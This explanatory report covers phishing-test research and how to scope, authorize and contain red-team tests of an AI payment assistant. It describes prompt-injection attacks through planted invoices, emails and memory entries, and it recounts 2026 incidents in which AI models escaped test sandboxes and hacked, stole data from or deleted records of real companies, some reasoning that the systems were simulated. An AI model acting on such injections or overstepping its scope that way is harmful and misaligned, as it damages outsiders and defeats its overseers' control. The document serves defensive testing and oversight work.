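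Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found evidence that the scale works on average. They sent one simulated email to each of 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. Three of the company's security staff had sorted the 19 email templates into easy, medium and hard. The click rate rose from 7.0% for the easy emails to 15.0% for the hard ones. But difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, which they attribute to clicks being rare. A manager can use the scale to see that two campaigns aren't comparable, but not to work out one campaign's result from the other's.

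### What training achieved in the trials

Many organizations use simulated phishing to teach as well as to measure. In embedded training, anyone who clicks sees a page explaining that the email was a test and how to spot phishing in the future. Measuring whether this helps requires a control group of similar employees who get the same emails but no lesson.

UC San Diego Health randomly divided employees into five groups of about 3,950, including a control group that saw only an error page after clicking a link in a simulated phishing email. The other four groups saw a lesson that was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for. The researchers also varied the order of the emails so that a drop in clicks caused by easier emails wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

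The trained groups' average failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. In the statistical model, which adjusted for the lure and the month, training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5% (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 14%). Training made hardly any difference against the vacation email. In the control group, 31.0% clicked, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% in the trained groups. The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better, as employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

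One reason is that few people read the lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who were given one but didn't finish it. The exercise may have helped them, or conscientious people may be more likely both to finish exercises and to check their email. Ho and colleagues lean towards a real benefit, because people who finished the plain-text lesson had no such advantage, but they leave the question open.

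The Swiss trial found that employees given training fell for simulated phishing emails more often than those who weren't. Lain and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. From July 2019 to October 2020, the company sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half of the employees were shown an optional training page whenever they fell for one. The trained half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the untrained half, and dangerous actions were 27% more common in the trained half.

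The researchers suggest that a false sense of security may explain this. Of the respondents who remembered seeing the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the survey, so it offers only weak support for this explanation.

The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Both groups tested optional lessons on people who had other work to do, and in both trials the lessons had a small effect compared with the difference between a weak lure and a strong one. A later, smaller trial by Lain's group, which Ho and colleagues describe, found a slight benefit from training. But an email threatening consequences for future failures worked just as well, which suggests that the reminder mattered more than the content of the training.

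Rozema and Davis also found no significant effect from either video lectures or lectures plus exercises. Their trial is weaker evidence on this point than its size suggests, because only 462 of the 12,511 employees were in the untrained group, too few to reliably detect a gain as small as the one in San Diego. An early poster from the same project, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), used a sample of about 4,000 and reported that interactive training had raised reporting of suspicious emails by 37%, but the effect was not significant in the full study.

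Researchers at the University of South Florida (2025) are more hopeful about giving everyone an explanation after the exercise ends, including the people who didn't click. In large experiments, they found that employees learn better this way. A lesson at the moment of failure can make people feel exposed and defensive, and it doesn't reach those who happened to avoid that email. Sending the explanation to everyone also fits the rule against singling people out, because it doesn't reveal who clicked.

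### Employees as an alarm

Click rates measure only employees' failures, but the Swiss company also gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and those reports were among the trial's most encouraging results. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if criminals sent a phishing email to 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, with the first report probably arriving within five minutes. The security team could then remove the email from the other inboxes.

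Employees were right in 68% of their reports, and they kept reporting throughout the 15 months. Software sorted the reports first, which left the IT department about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. In the last five months, employees' reports led the researchers to 252 real phishing campaigns, which included 28,830 emails.

However, the first report doesn't always come before the first click. Rozema and Davis looked at each combination of email template and training group, and found that someone reported the email before anyone clicked in 36 to 55% of cases, depending on the condition. A report after the first click can still protect everyone else, but a fraudster who needs only one clerk to change one account number may already have succeeded.

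Automatic warnings helped more than training did. The Swiss company put a short caution above some of the simulated emails, and employees who saw it clicked about a third as often as those who saw none. A longer warning that gave reasons did no better. The test somewhat overstated the warnings' effect, because the company put them only on simulated emails, and staff may have learned that a warning meant a test.

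The company dropped one planned email, which imitated a chief executive asking for money, because it caused so much confusion internally. As a result, the researchers could not measure a type of fraud that matters greatly to accounts departments. The profession's rules on approved pretexts and emergency contacts cover this sort of problem quite well.

The rules for measurement are much less detailed. Under PTES, testers are expected to report the ratio of successes to failures, but not the difficulty of the lure. Scarfone and colleagues wrote their guide eleven years before NIST researchers first published the Phish Scale, a method for rating that difficulty. Testers can therefore follow the rules on permission and the treatment of employees and still report a misleading number. To interpret a click rate, the 400-person firm needs to see the email, its difficulty rating for the people who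 received it, the number of recipients and which action counted as a failure. Before crediting a training course with an improvement, it also needs a comparison group of untrained employees who got the same email in the same month. Otherwise, a fall in the click rate from 12% to 5% may only mean that the second email was less convincing.

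## What has to be in scope when the target is an agent?

To interpret a test of the AI assistant, the 400-person firm needs to know exactly which model, permissions and connected tools the assistant had when the testers attacked it, just as it needs to see the email to interpret a phishing test's click rate. A scope for test phone calls to the accounts department can be short, because the phones, mailboxes and dates identify the target well enough and the same clerks will probably be there throughout. A similar scope for the assistant would list only a web address and an account name, which could stay the same while the provider replaced the model, an administrator raised the payment limit from $500 to $5,000, or someone connected the company calendar.

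According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), testers red-team a language model to find harmful text, but they red-team an agent to find harmful actions, which may span several steps, tools and sessions. A test that checked only an agent's text would miss one that replies politely while sending private files to a stranger.

### Describing the target

The description starts with the model's exact version, since a provider may sell several versions under one name. It should include settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and so how much its behaviour varies between identical runs. It should also quote the full system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's request. One added line telling the assistant never to take bank details from an email could change the result of the whole test.

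The scope should list each tool's permissions as well as its name. "Can make payments" leaves out the payment limit, the account the money comes from and whether the assistant may add a new payee. The operator's list of tools may also be wrong. The method in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has testers look for undeclared tools and for combinations of tools with unplanned effects. For example, the firm's assistant can read mail and open web pages. An attacker could try to combine these seemingly harmless abilities by making the assistant copy a private email into the address of a page on the attacker's own site, then open that page.

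The contents of the assistant's memory and data sources matter too. A planted email with a false account number for the contractor has to override the real number if that is already in memory, but has nothing to override if the memory is empty.

The scope should state which safeguards are on, because many are optional. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), which covers attacks on AI hacking tools, is a good model. It keeps each tool's default settings but assumes that any optional guardrails or sandbox (a sealed-off area for running programs) are active. None of the tools asked a person for approval, so the paper needed no assumptions about how people would behave. The firm's assistant does ask for approval of payments of $500 or more. Its scope therefore has to name the approvers and describe what they see, because a manager whose screen shows only "cleaning contractor, $960" can't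 notice a changed account number.

The scope also has to list every channel through which an outsider's text can reach the agent. Because the model can't reliably tell data from instructions, any text the agent reads could carry an attack. That includes an email's subject line, sender name, body and attachments, the web pages the agent opens, and anything it saved to memory in earlier sessions. Outsiders' text can also arrive indirectly, such as when one employee forwards a supplier's message to another.

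The scope needs a threat model because attackers differ in which channels they can use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking whether the attacker can only type requests as a user, or can also plant text in a tool's output or write to the agent's memory. Even specialists sometimes omit the threat model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 proposed systems for managing agents' permissions, six of which had none.

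### Starting from the harm

Testers could easily run a ready-made list of attack prompts against the assistant and count how many work, but that count might include harmless successes, such as a prompt that makes the assistant answer in rhyme. It might also miss a polite email about new bank details, because nothing in it looks like an attack.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a six-step workflow. In the first step, the operator writes down what it wants to protect as objectives specific enough to test. This firm worries about paying the wrong person, so one objective could be that no money goes to a bank account that an accounts employee hasn't confirmed by phone. Another could be that no payroll data leaves the firm.

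The testers then work out which of the assistant's behaviours could break each objective. For payments, these include reading the invoice, saving an account number, calling the payment tool and telling the employee what it did. Testers who watched only Monday's payments would miss any later damage from a saved account number.

The scope also has to include the influence surfaces, the places where an attacker can affect those behaviours, which depend on who the attacker is. An outsider can send email or publish a web page. A dishonest employee could edit the supplier list, and a criminal who had broken into the contractor's mailbox could reply inside a genuine conversation. The firm has to decide which of these attackers the testers should imitate.

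In the fourth step, the testers define what counts as a failure. In Allahbakhsh and colleagues' security-alert example, the assistant fails if it downgrades a serious incident so far that nobody escalates it, but not if it words a summary badly. For the firm's assistant, a failure might be a payment to an unconfirmed account, or an email containing payroll data to an outside address. Setting the criteria early stops testers from counting every odd output as a failure and makes it harder for a seller to explain away a bad result.

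The fifth step is to run the scenarios, starting with a baseline run that contains no attack. The baseline shows whether the assistant sends money to the wrong supplier even when all the invoices are genuine, so the testers don't mistakenly attribute that error to a planted email. They then add the email and repeat the run with everything else unchanged. For each run, they record the model version, system prompt, settings, memory, tool permissions and tool calls.

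Finally, the testers collect evidence that connects the attacker's action to the broken objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject "the model was fooled" as too vague. A usable finding would be that an outsider with no account at the firm sent one email, and that in 9 of 50 runs the assistant paid $480 to an account nobody had confirmed.

This approach makes the results relevant to the firm, but it limits the test to harms that someone at the firm has imagined. The courthouse test in Adel revealed faulty access cards, which nobody had set out to check. A scope can allow for such surprises by reserving a day or two for goals that the testers choose. The operator can also check published lists of threats for harms it has forgotten.

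### What the published guides supply

The most detailed list of tests is in the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The guide has twelve threat categories, and the table adds a possible test of the firm's assistant for each.

| Category | Possible test of the invoice assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Authorization and control hijacking | Grant it temporary access to a payroll folder and check whether the access ends with the task |
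| Checker-out-of-the-loop | Split a $960 invoice into two of $480, so that no manager sees either |
| Critical system interaction | Try to make it send unsafe or malformed orders to the payment system |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Plant an instruction to pay in a supplier's email |
| Hallucination exploitation | Send an invoice with no account number and see whether it invents one |
| Impact chain and blast radius | Use a hijacked assistant's access to reach other systems |
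| Knowledge base poisoning | Change an entry in the supplier list it consults |
| Memory and context manipulation | Plant a false account number in one session and look for it in the next |
| Multi-agent exploitation | None, unless it deals with another agent, such as a supplier's billing agent |
| Resource and service exhaustion | Flood it with very long invoices |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Replace a plug-in it relies on with a tampered version |
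| Untraceability | Check whether the logs show which email led to which payment |

For each category, the guide gives requirements, steps and sometimes sample prompts. The steps for human oversight are especially useful for an assistant with a payment limit. Testers request a sensitive operation and check that it can't proceed without approval, then delay the human's response to an alert and see whether the system escalates the alert.

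The guide leaves the threat model, the ranking of risks, the detailed remedies and most ordinary application security to the tester. Those gaps matter when a firm uses it to write a scope. For instance, the sample prompts in the first category are commands from someone who can already give the agent orders, such as a request to unlock an employee's account. The firm fears an outsider who can only send mail, so its testers would have to rewrite the prompts. A scope copied from the twelve headings could also easily omit ordinary software flaws, such as the forged mouse click in Claude for Chrome.

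OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, published the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. The ten risks are agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. OWASP provides mitigations for these risks, but testers still have to choose the attacks, the setting and the criteria for failure.

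The planted invoice alone involves at least three of the ten risks, because it hijacks the assistant's goal, makes it misuse the payment tool and poisons its memory. *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI*, from Straiker, which sells agent testing, describes a similar chain in which a hijacked goal leads to a misused tool and then to failures that people miss because they trust the agent. Testers could miss such a chain if the scope has them test each risk separately.

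OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is the oldest and most general of the three, and the most useful on scoping. It calls for a precise statement of which models and systems the testers will attack, which kinds of test they will run and what they must leave alone. Its rules of engagement cover the test environment, data handling, emergencies and the ability to undo changes. It recommends starting with applications that handle sensitive data or trigger business actions, which would put the invoice assistant near the top of most firms' lists. It divides the work into four areas: the model, the safeguards around it, the wider system, and how that system behaves when interacting with people and other agents. Much of the guide concerns bias, toxic language and misinformation, which matter less for an assistant that pays bills. It lists techniques, which testers have to turn into procedures.

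For agents, the general guide repeats twelve headings almost word for word from an unfinished Cloud Security Alliance draft, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence that these are the right categories. OWASP has since produced a longer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, available on its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project page. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, it has eight phases, which begin with planning and scoping and include mapping every point where someone can reach or influence the system. Such a map would fill much of the gap in the earlier guides, but on 1 July 2026 the manual was still a draft open for public comment.

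For now, the firm could model the structure of its scope on OWASP's general guide, take test ideas from the Cloud Security Alliance, and check the result against the Top 10 for missed risks. It would still have to decide for itself which harm it fears most.

### Production, staging copy or simulated world

Only a test on the live assistant includes everything a real attacker would meet, such as the firm's mail filter, the permissions administrators actually set, busy managers, and the bank's fraud checks. It can also show whether anyone notices the attack. But a successful attack may move real money or expose real mail, and a false account number may stay in the assistant's memory after the test ends. The attack may also reach systems owned by outsiders, and testers need separate permission for those.

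These risks keep the number of attempts low, and a few attempts can't measure a rare failure. If an attack works 3.4% of the time, as the disguised payloads did in the public competition, 20 independent attempts have about an even chance of producing no successes (0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50), so a clean result would be poor evidence that the assistant was safe.

A staging copy is a second installation of the product, with the same model, system prompt and software but invented mailboxes and a payment system that moves no money. Testers can return it to its starting state and repeat an attack hundreds of times. Its results can mislead if it differs from the real deployment. The copy's administrator may have given it broader permissions for convenience or connected it to a mailbox with no spam filter, and the dummy payment system may accept orders that a bank would query. A missing spam filter makes the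 assistant look worse than it is, while a nearly empty mailbox could make it look better, because a planted invoice is easier to spot there than among genuine correspondence. OWASP's general guide recommends test environments that closely resemble the real deployment, including its types of user and patterns of use.

In a simulated world, the tools themselves are imitations. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) presents a controllable simulation platform with separate tests for direct and indirect attacks. Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, also runs agents in a sandbox with tools, and Microsoft's PyRIT can score an attack by the agent's tool calls instead of its text. Simulation is the safest setting for attacks that no firm would allow elsewhere, such as emptying its bank account, and it lets a seller run the same tests on every new version. But the simulated office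 has different filters, permissions and suppliers from the 400-person firm. A successful attack shows that it can work on that model in those surroundings, but a failed one is little evidence about the firm. A model may also behave differently if its surroundings look artificial.

The firm should do most of its testing on a staging copy, after comparing the copy's permissions and filters with those of the live system. It can then repeat a few of the successful attacks on the live assistant, using tiny invoices and a bank account the firm owns.

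### A scope for the invoice assistant

Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the authorization to specify which behaviours testers may challenge and which manipulations they may use, because permission to attack a server doesn't obviously cover planting a false invoice. The following scope, with invented details, specifies both in about a page.

| Item | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Objectives | No money goes to a bank account that accounts staff haven't confirmed by phone. No payroll data leaves the firm. |
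| Attacker | An outsider who wants money, can send email and publish web pages, knows who the cleaning contractor is, and has no account at the firm |
| Dates and setting | Staging copy, 5–15 April 2027, with the last two days for goals the testers choose. Live assistant, 16 April, with five invoices of $5 each. |
| Model and system prompt | The provider's release of 1 March 2027 at default settings; system prompt version 14, attached in full |
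| Tools and permissions | Read staff mail, open web pages, send mail, save to memory, and pay existing or new payees, without approval below $500 |
| Memory and data | Twelve invented mailboxes and 40 invented suppliers. Testers restore the saved memory before each staging run, and delete their own entries after the live test. |
| Safeguards | The firm's mail filter and the provider's injection filter, both on |
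| Human approval | Two accounts managers review payments of $500 or more on the usual screen, without knowing which are attacks |
| Permitted channels | Email subject, sender name, body and attachments; web pages that the testers own; memory, but only through these |
| Failure | A payment to an unconfirmed account, or payroll data sent outside. Testers report blocked attempts separately. |
| Exclusions | Real suppliers, staff's personal accounts, live payroll data, the bank's and the provider's own systems, other customers' data, and attacks meant to overload a service |
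| Stop at once if | Money reaches an account the firm doesn't own, a real supplier's details change, or the testers find a real intruder |
| Results void after | Any change to the model, system prompt, tools, permissions, memory design, safeguards or approval step, or any new source of outside text |

The live invoices are far below the approval limit, so they test the mail filter and the staff's alertness but not the managers. The managers face attacks only in staging, where they know a test is under way and may be more careful than usual. The firm could correct for that with a live invoice above $500, but this would put more money at risk. Because the test excludes real suppliers, it can't show what would happen if a criminal took over the contractor's mailbox, so the firm shouldn't treat a good result as reassurance about that.

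The last row applies mainly to clean results. An attack that failed in April may work after the provider changes something in May, whereas an attack that succeeded in April still shows that the April version was vulnerable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that an agent that passed at deployment may fail after a model upgrade, and recommends turning every attack testers find into an automatic test that each new version must pass before release. These tests take little effort to run and catch old faults that return, but they can't replace a new round of attacks when the product gains a new power. For example, if the firm let the assistant read the company calendar, the assistant could pass every old test even though nobody had tested an attack through a meeting invitation.

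Some changes don't need to void anything. Adding an employee with the same permissions as the others doesn't change the assistant, and neither does redesigning the home page, as long as the approval screen stays the same.

The firm can apply these terms only if it learns about the changes. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an organization that runs an email and payments agent on its own tuned model, or on a commercial model inside its private cloud. Such an organization may be able to freeze the version during the test and afterward. A firm that rents its assistant over the internet usually depends on the provider, so its contract should require notice of each update or allow the firm to stay on a fixed version. If the provider agrees to neither, the report can give the dates of the test, but the result may no longer hold a week later.

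## Who can authorize the test, and what is owed to outsiders?

The 400-person firm could sign its one-page scope, but that would authorize testing only of what it owns. The assistant runs on a provider's model, sends payment orders to a bank and keeps its mail on a cloud company's servers. It also reads messages from suppliers who don't know about the test. All of these people and companies have a claim over some part of the test.

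### Whose permission the firm needs

| Party | Can permit | Cannot permit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm, as operator | Attacks on its own settings, approval steps, accounts and work mailboxes | Breaches of the provider's terms, or attacks on systems it rents |
| The model provider | Attempts to get past the model's safeguards | Access to the firm's mail or the bank's systems |
| Owners of connected tools, such as the mail host and the bank | Test traffic and false orders on their own systems | Use of their other customers' data |
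| Owners and hosts of websites | Planted text on their pages | Harm to visitors, including other people's agents |
| Staff and outside correspondents | Use of their own personal details | Attacks on anyone's systems |

The provider's permission is easy to overlook, because the firm has paid for the product and may assume it can attack its own copy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits input to the company's products, including end users of products that other companies build on its Claude models. One clause leaves room for security testing with the system owner's authorization. Another forbids bypassing the products' guardrails without Anthropic's prior authorization, and gives jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions) and prompt injection as examples. The planted invoice is a prompt injection, so a cautious firm whose assistant runs on Claude would get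 Anthropic's written agreement as well as signing the scope itself.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They don't define "unsolicited", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a test that the operator has paid for but OpenAI hasn't requested. OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case, and each one covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement also bars business customers from bypassing protective measures and makes any connected outside service subject to its own terms.

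Membership of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* doesn't by itself authorize a testing company to attack Claude. The program loosens Claude's safeguards for vetted professionals who use Claude as a tool, for example to write the attack emails, but the *Usage Policy* still applies in full. Using Claude for penetration testing requires the program's "Red Team" tier, which only organizations can join, and work for clients requires a second approval. In-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks but is currently taking longer.

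Owners of connected systems have their own procedures for testing. PTES notes that some cloud companies require request forms or a booked time, that an internet provider may block traffic that looks malicious, and that a web host needs to know a test's scope and timing. Testers may also need to protect outsiders' agents. If they put a false payment instruction on a public page, another company's assistant could read it. They can reduce this risk by putting the page behind a password that only the firm's assistant has.

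The firm can't realistically ask everyone who writes to its staff for consent. The staging copy avoids most of this problem because its mailboxes and suppliers are invented. During the live test, however, the assistant will read real mail alongside the five false invoices, and the testers' logs may record both. The firm should set those logs to keep only the tool calls and the planted messages. PTES names the European Union as a place where strict privacy law can change how testers carry out social engineering, and the same caution makes sense when testing an agent that reads mail.

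When the answers differ, the testers may do only what everyone with authority over a given step has allowed, and an unanswered request doesn't count as permission. Suppose the firm and the provider agree to the planted invoices, but the bank refuses to accept false payment orders. The testers can use an imitation payment system instead. If the provider refuses, they can't substitute another model, because the provider's model is part of what they are testing.

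A provider also has more to lose from a test than a bank does, because the results may embarrass it. The firm has the most leverage before it buys, so it could ask then for a contract term that lets its chosen testers attack its own installation. The provider would receive notice but could not veto individual attacks.

### Researchers whom nobody hired

A researcher who buys the same assistant and attacks it at home has no client, signed scope or authorization letter. In the United States, the main law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also prohibits unauthorized access. Under both laws, permission matters more than motive. A researcher who plants text in their own mailbox to fool their own assistant is probably fairly safe legally, though they may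 break the provider's terms. Sending the same text to a stranger's assistant to obtain the stranger's mail looks much more like a crime.

The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. Its definition covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and it would not have helped the two testers arrested at the Iowa courthouse, because they faced state charges. It may also leave out some AI research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders to report flaws, made this point in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. For example, someone who tests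 an assistant for biased answers isn't looking for a security flaw in the usual sense.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend the researcher's account. This promise matters because a researcher can't test a hosted model without an account, and companies had suspended researchers without warning, reasons or a chance to appeal. None of the seven leading developers assessed in the paper offered comprehensive protection, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

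In January 2026, HackerOne announced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a ready-made promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to waive, on a limited basis, any terms of service that would interfere with good-faith AI research. The company also agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for getting around technical protections. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will, on request, take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith.

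This covers much of the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The statement doesn't mention account suspensions, though waiving the terms should remove the usual reason for one. The statement applies only to systems the company owns or controls. If the 400-person firm adopted it, a researcher could attack the firm's settings and approval steps, but would still need the provider's permission to get past the model's safeguards. HackerOne also advises that a company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith and shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards, but the statement companies adopt includes neither rule, so a researcher can't count on them.

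The largest providers prefer to invite research on their own terms. OpenAI (2026) bans unsolicited testing, but in March it opened a public bounty program for safety problems. The program covers text from an attacker that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, but only if the attack works at least half the time. A planted invoice that fooled the assistant in 9 of 50 runs would not qualify, even though the firm would have reason to worry about it. Jailbreaks are outside the program, and researchers who test connections to outside tools must obey those tools' terms. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, researchers should do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw and should not delete data or take it away.

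Longpre and colleagues argue for wider protection mainly because they think a company shouldn't choose who examines it. They describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its access programs. They also think that fear of suspension pushes people towards milder subjects, such as a model's text instead of its use of tools. This would be a serious loss for research on agents, which use tools to take actions such as moving money. The evidence is informal, because it comes from the team's discussions among themselves and with colleagues. It shows that researchers worry about this, but not how much research the worry has prevented.

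The main objection to promising never to suspend researchers is that thieves would claim to be researchers, and a thief who practises on a private copy of the assistant looks just like a researcher until the theft. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits vouch for people, or letting companies keep suspending accounts as long as they offer a transparent appeal. Vetting individuals appears practical, since Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program aims to do it within two days for its lowest tier, but Anthropic makes the decisions and can withdraw access at its own discretion.

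An honest company should give up little by promising not to sue, because the promise doesn't cover anyone who steals. It gives up more by promising not to suspend accounts, which makes sense only with some vetting of testers. The company cannot waive outsiders' rights with either promise. A sensible rule would protect anyone who attacks an assistant in accounts they own, with invented correspondents, and would require specific permission for any test that reaches a stranger's mail or money.

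### When the system under test acts on its own

These rules depend on a person reading the scope and stopping at its limits. In 2026, several AI models went past those limits during tests of their hacking ability. Those models were the attackers, whereas the firm's assistant would be the target. But testers also use AI agents to carry out attacks, and a target that can send mail or make payments may affect outsiders once it follows planted instructions.

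On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a closed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August the company found a fourth, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

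All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, the model was told to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

| Model | Effect on outsiders | How the model behaved |
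| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third parties' systems | It went on to attack after failing to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It took user data from a real company and deleted records | It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was in scope, because it shared the fictional target's name |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems | It kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary |
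| Internal research model | It broke into an unrelated company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment (how well their conduct matches their developers' intentions). That judgement relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It now attributes the models' conduct to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which they dismissed evidence that the systems were real.

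The new judgement rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence. When they added clues that Opus 4.7's attack was unauthorized, it went ahead much less often. Clearer clues that its surroundings were real changed Mythos 5's behavior little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A clear scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident but done little about the Mythos 5 one. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about those figures because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

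The misconfiguration was necessary for these four incidents, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented them. But misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation for such behaviour, because on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). Anthropic's account of the causes is an assessment of its own models, and the company has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate.

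A model's belief that a system is in scope doesn't mean the system's owner has consented. If an agent mistakenly accesses an outsider's system, computer misuse law offers the outsider limited help, because the American offence requires intentional access and no person chose that system. The contract for a test therefore has to name a person or company that is responsible for whatever the agent does, including outside the scope.

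### Keeping the test inside its limits

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, gives government advice to organizations that test the hacking ability of AI models and agents or prepare them for cyber defence work. It applies especially when these systems have reduced safeguards or access to networks, credentials or tools. Testers should first work out how an agent could misuse each kind of access, then give it as few permissions as possible and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. They should also rehearse the emergency shutdown to confirm that an operator can isolate the system. The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It doesn't cover securing live systems where agents already work, so the firm could use it for the staging copy but would need other guidance for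 the live test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists more specific practices for outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the environment has no internet access, and testers check this before every evaluation. They also let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, and fix any weakness it finds. They confirm that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. The prompt states what is in and out of scope as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open. In that case, "You do not have internet access" would be false and may lead the model to doubt what it sees.

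The last practice is to use a live monitor that ends the run if the agent leaves the scope. The monitor needs to check the agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Anthropic tried a new set of monitors that read the models' reasoning, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

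Testers can't isolate a system that people are using, so they need other safeguards. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten human professionals attack a large university's computer science networks. The test covered 12 sections of the network with about 8,000 machines, and the accounts had only a student's permissions. The university's disclosure policy gave the participants a safe harbour and forbade excessively disruptive or destructive actions. Even a routine scan can overload a service that people depend on, so the researchers also agreed on procedures for reporting and stopping harmful events.

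The agents had closer supervision. A member of the research team watched them at all times and could end the session, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network's logs for trouble. No agent went out of scope. The researchers worked with IT staff to fix the flaws that the participants found.

That result is better evidence that the arrangement works than that the agents show restraint. The study used a few agents built on 2025 models, and the longest runs lasted 16 hours. Constant human attention also takes a lot of staff time. It would be impossible for the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, but it is practical for a one-day test with five invoices. The firm could have one tester watch the assistant's tool calls, with the power to disconnect it, and one administrator watch the mail system and the bank account.

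### Duties to bystanders

The testers should leave nothing behind that could still work as an attack. They can keep a list of every email, web page and memory entry they plant, and delete each one when the test ends. Deleting the originals may not be enough, because an employee may have forwarded a false invoice, or the assistant may have saved the invoice's instruction in different words. If every false invoice uses an account number that appears nowhere else, the testers can search for that number in mailboxes, memory and supplier records. They should also clean up quickly. The malicious software published by Mythos 5 was public for only about an hour before the repository's security systems removed it, but 15 systems had already run it.

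Testers will sometimes see personal data by accident, such as an employee's medical appointment in a mailbox that the assistant searched. They should stop reading, note where the message was and what kind of data it held, and tell the firm's named contact without copying the contents. They also need to check where the data has gone, because giving the full log to an AI model for analysis may create another copy at the provider. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program generally requires members to let Anthropic retain their data, and its exemption covers only internal use. A testing company should therefore tell its client before putting the client's mail through such a tool.

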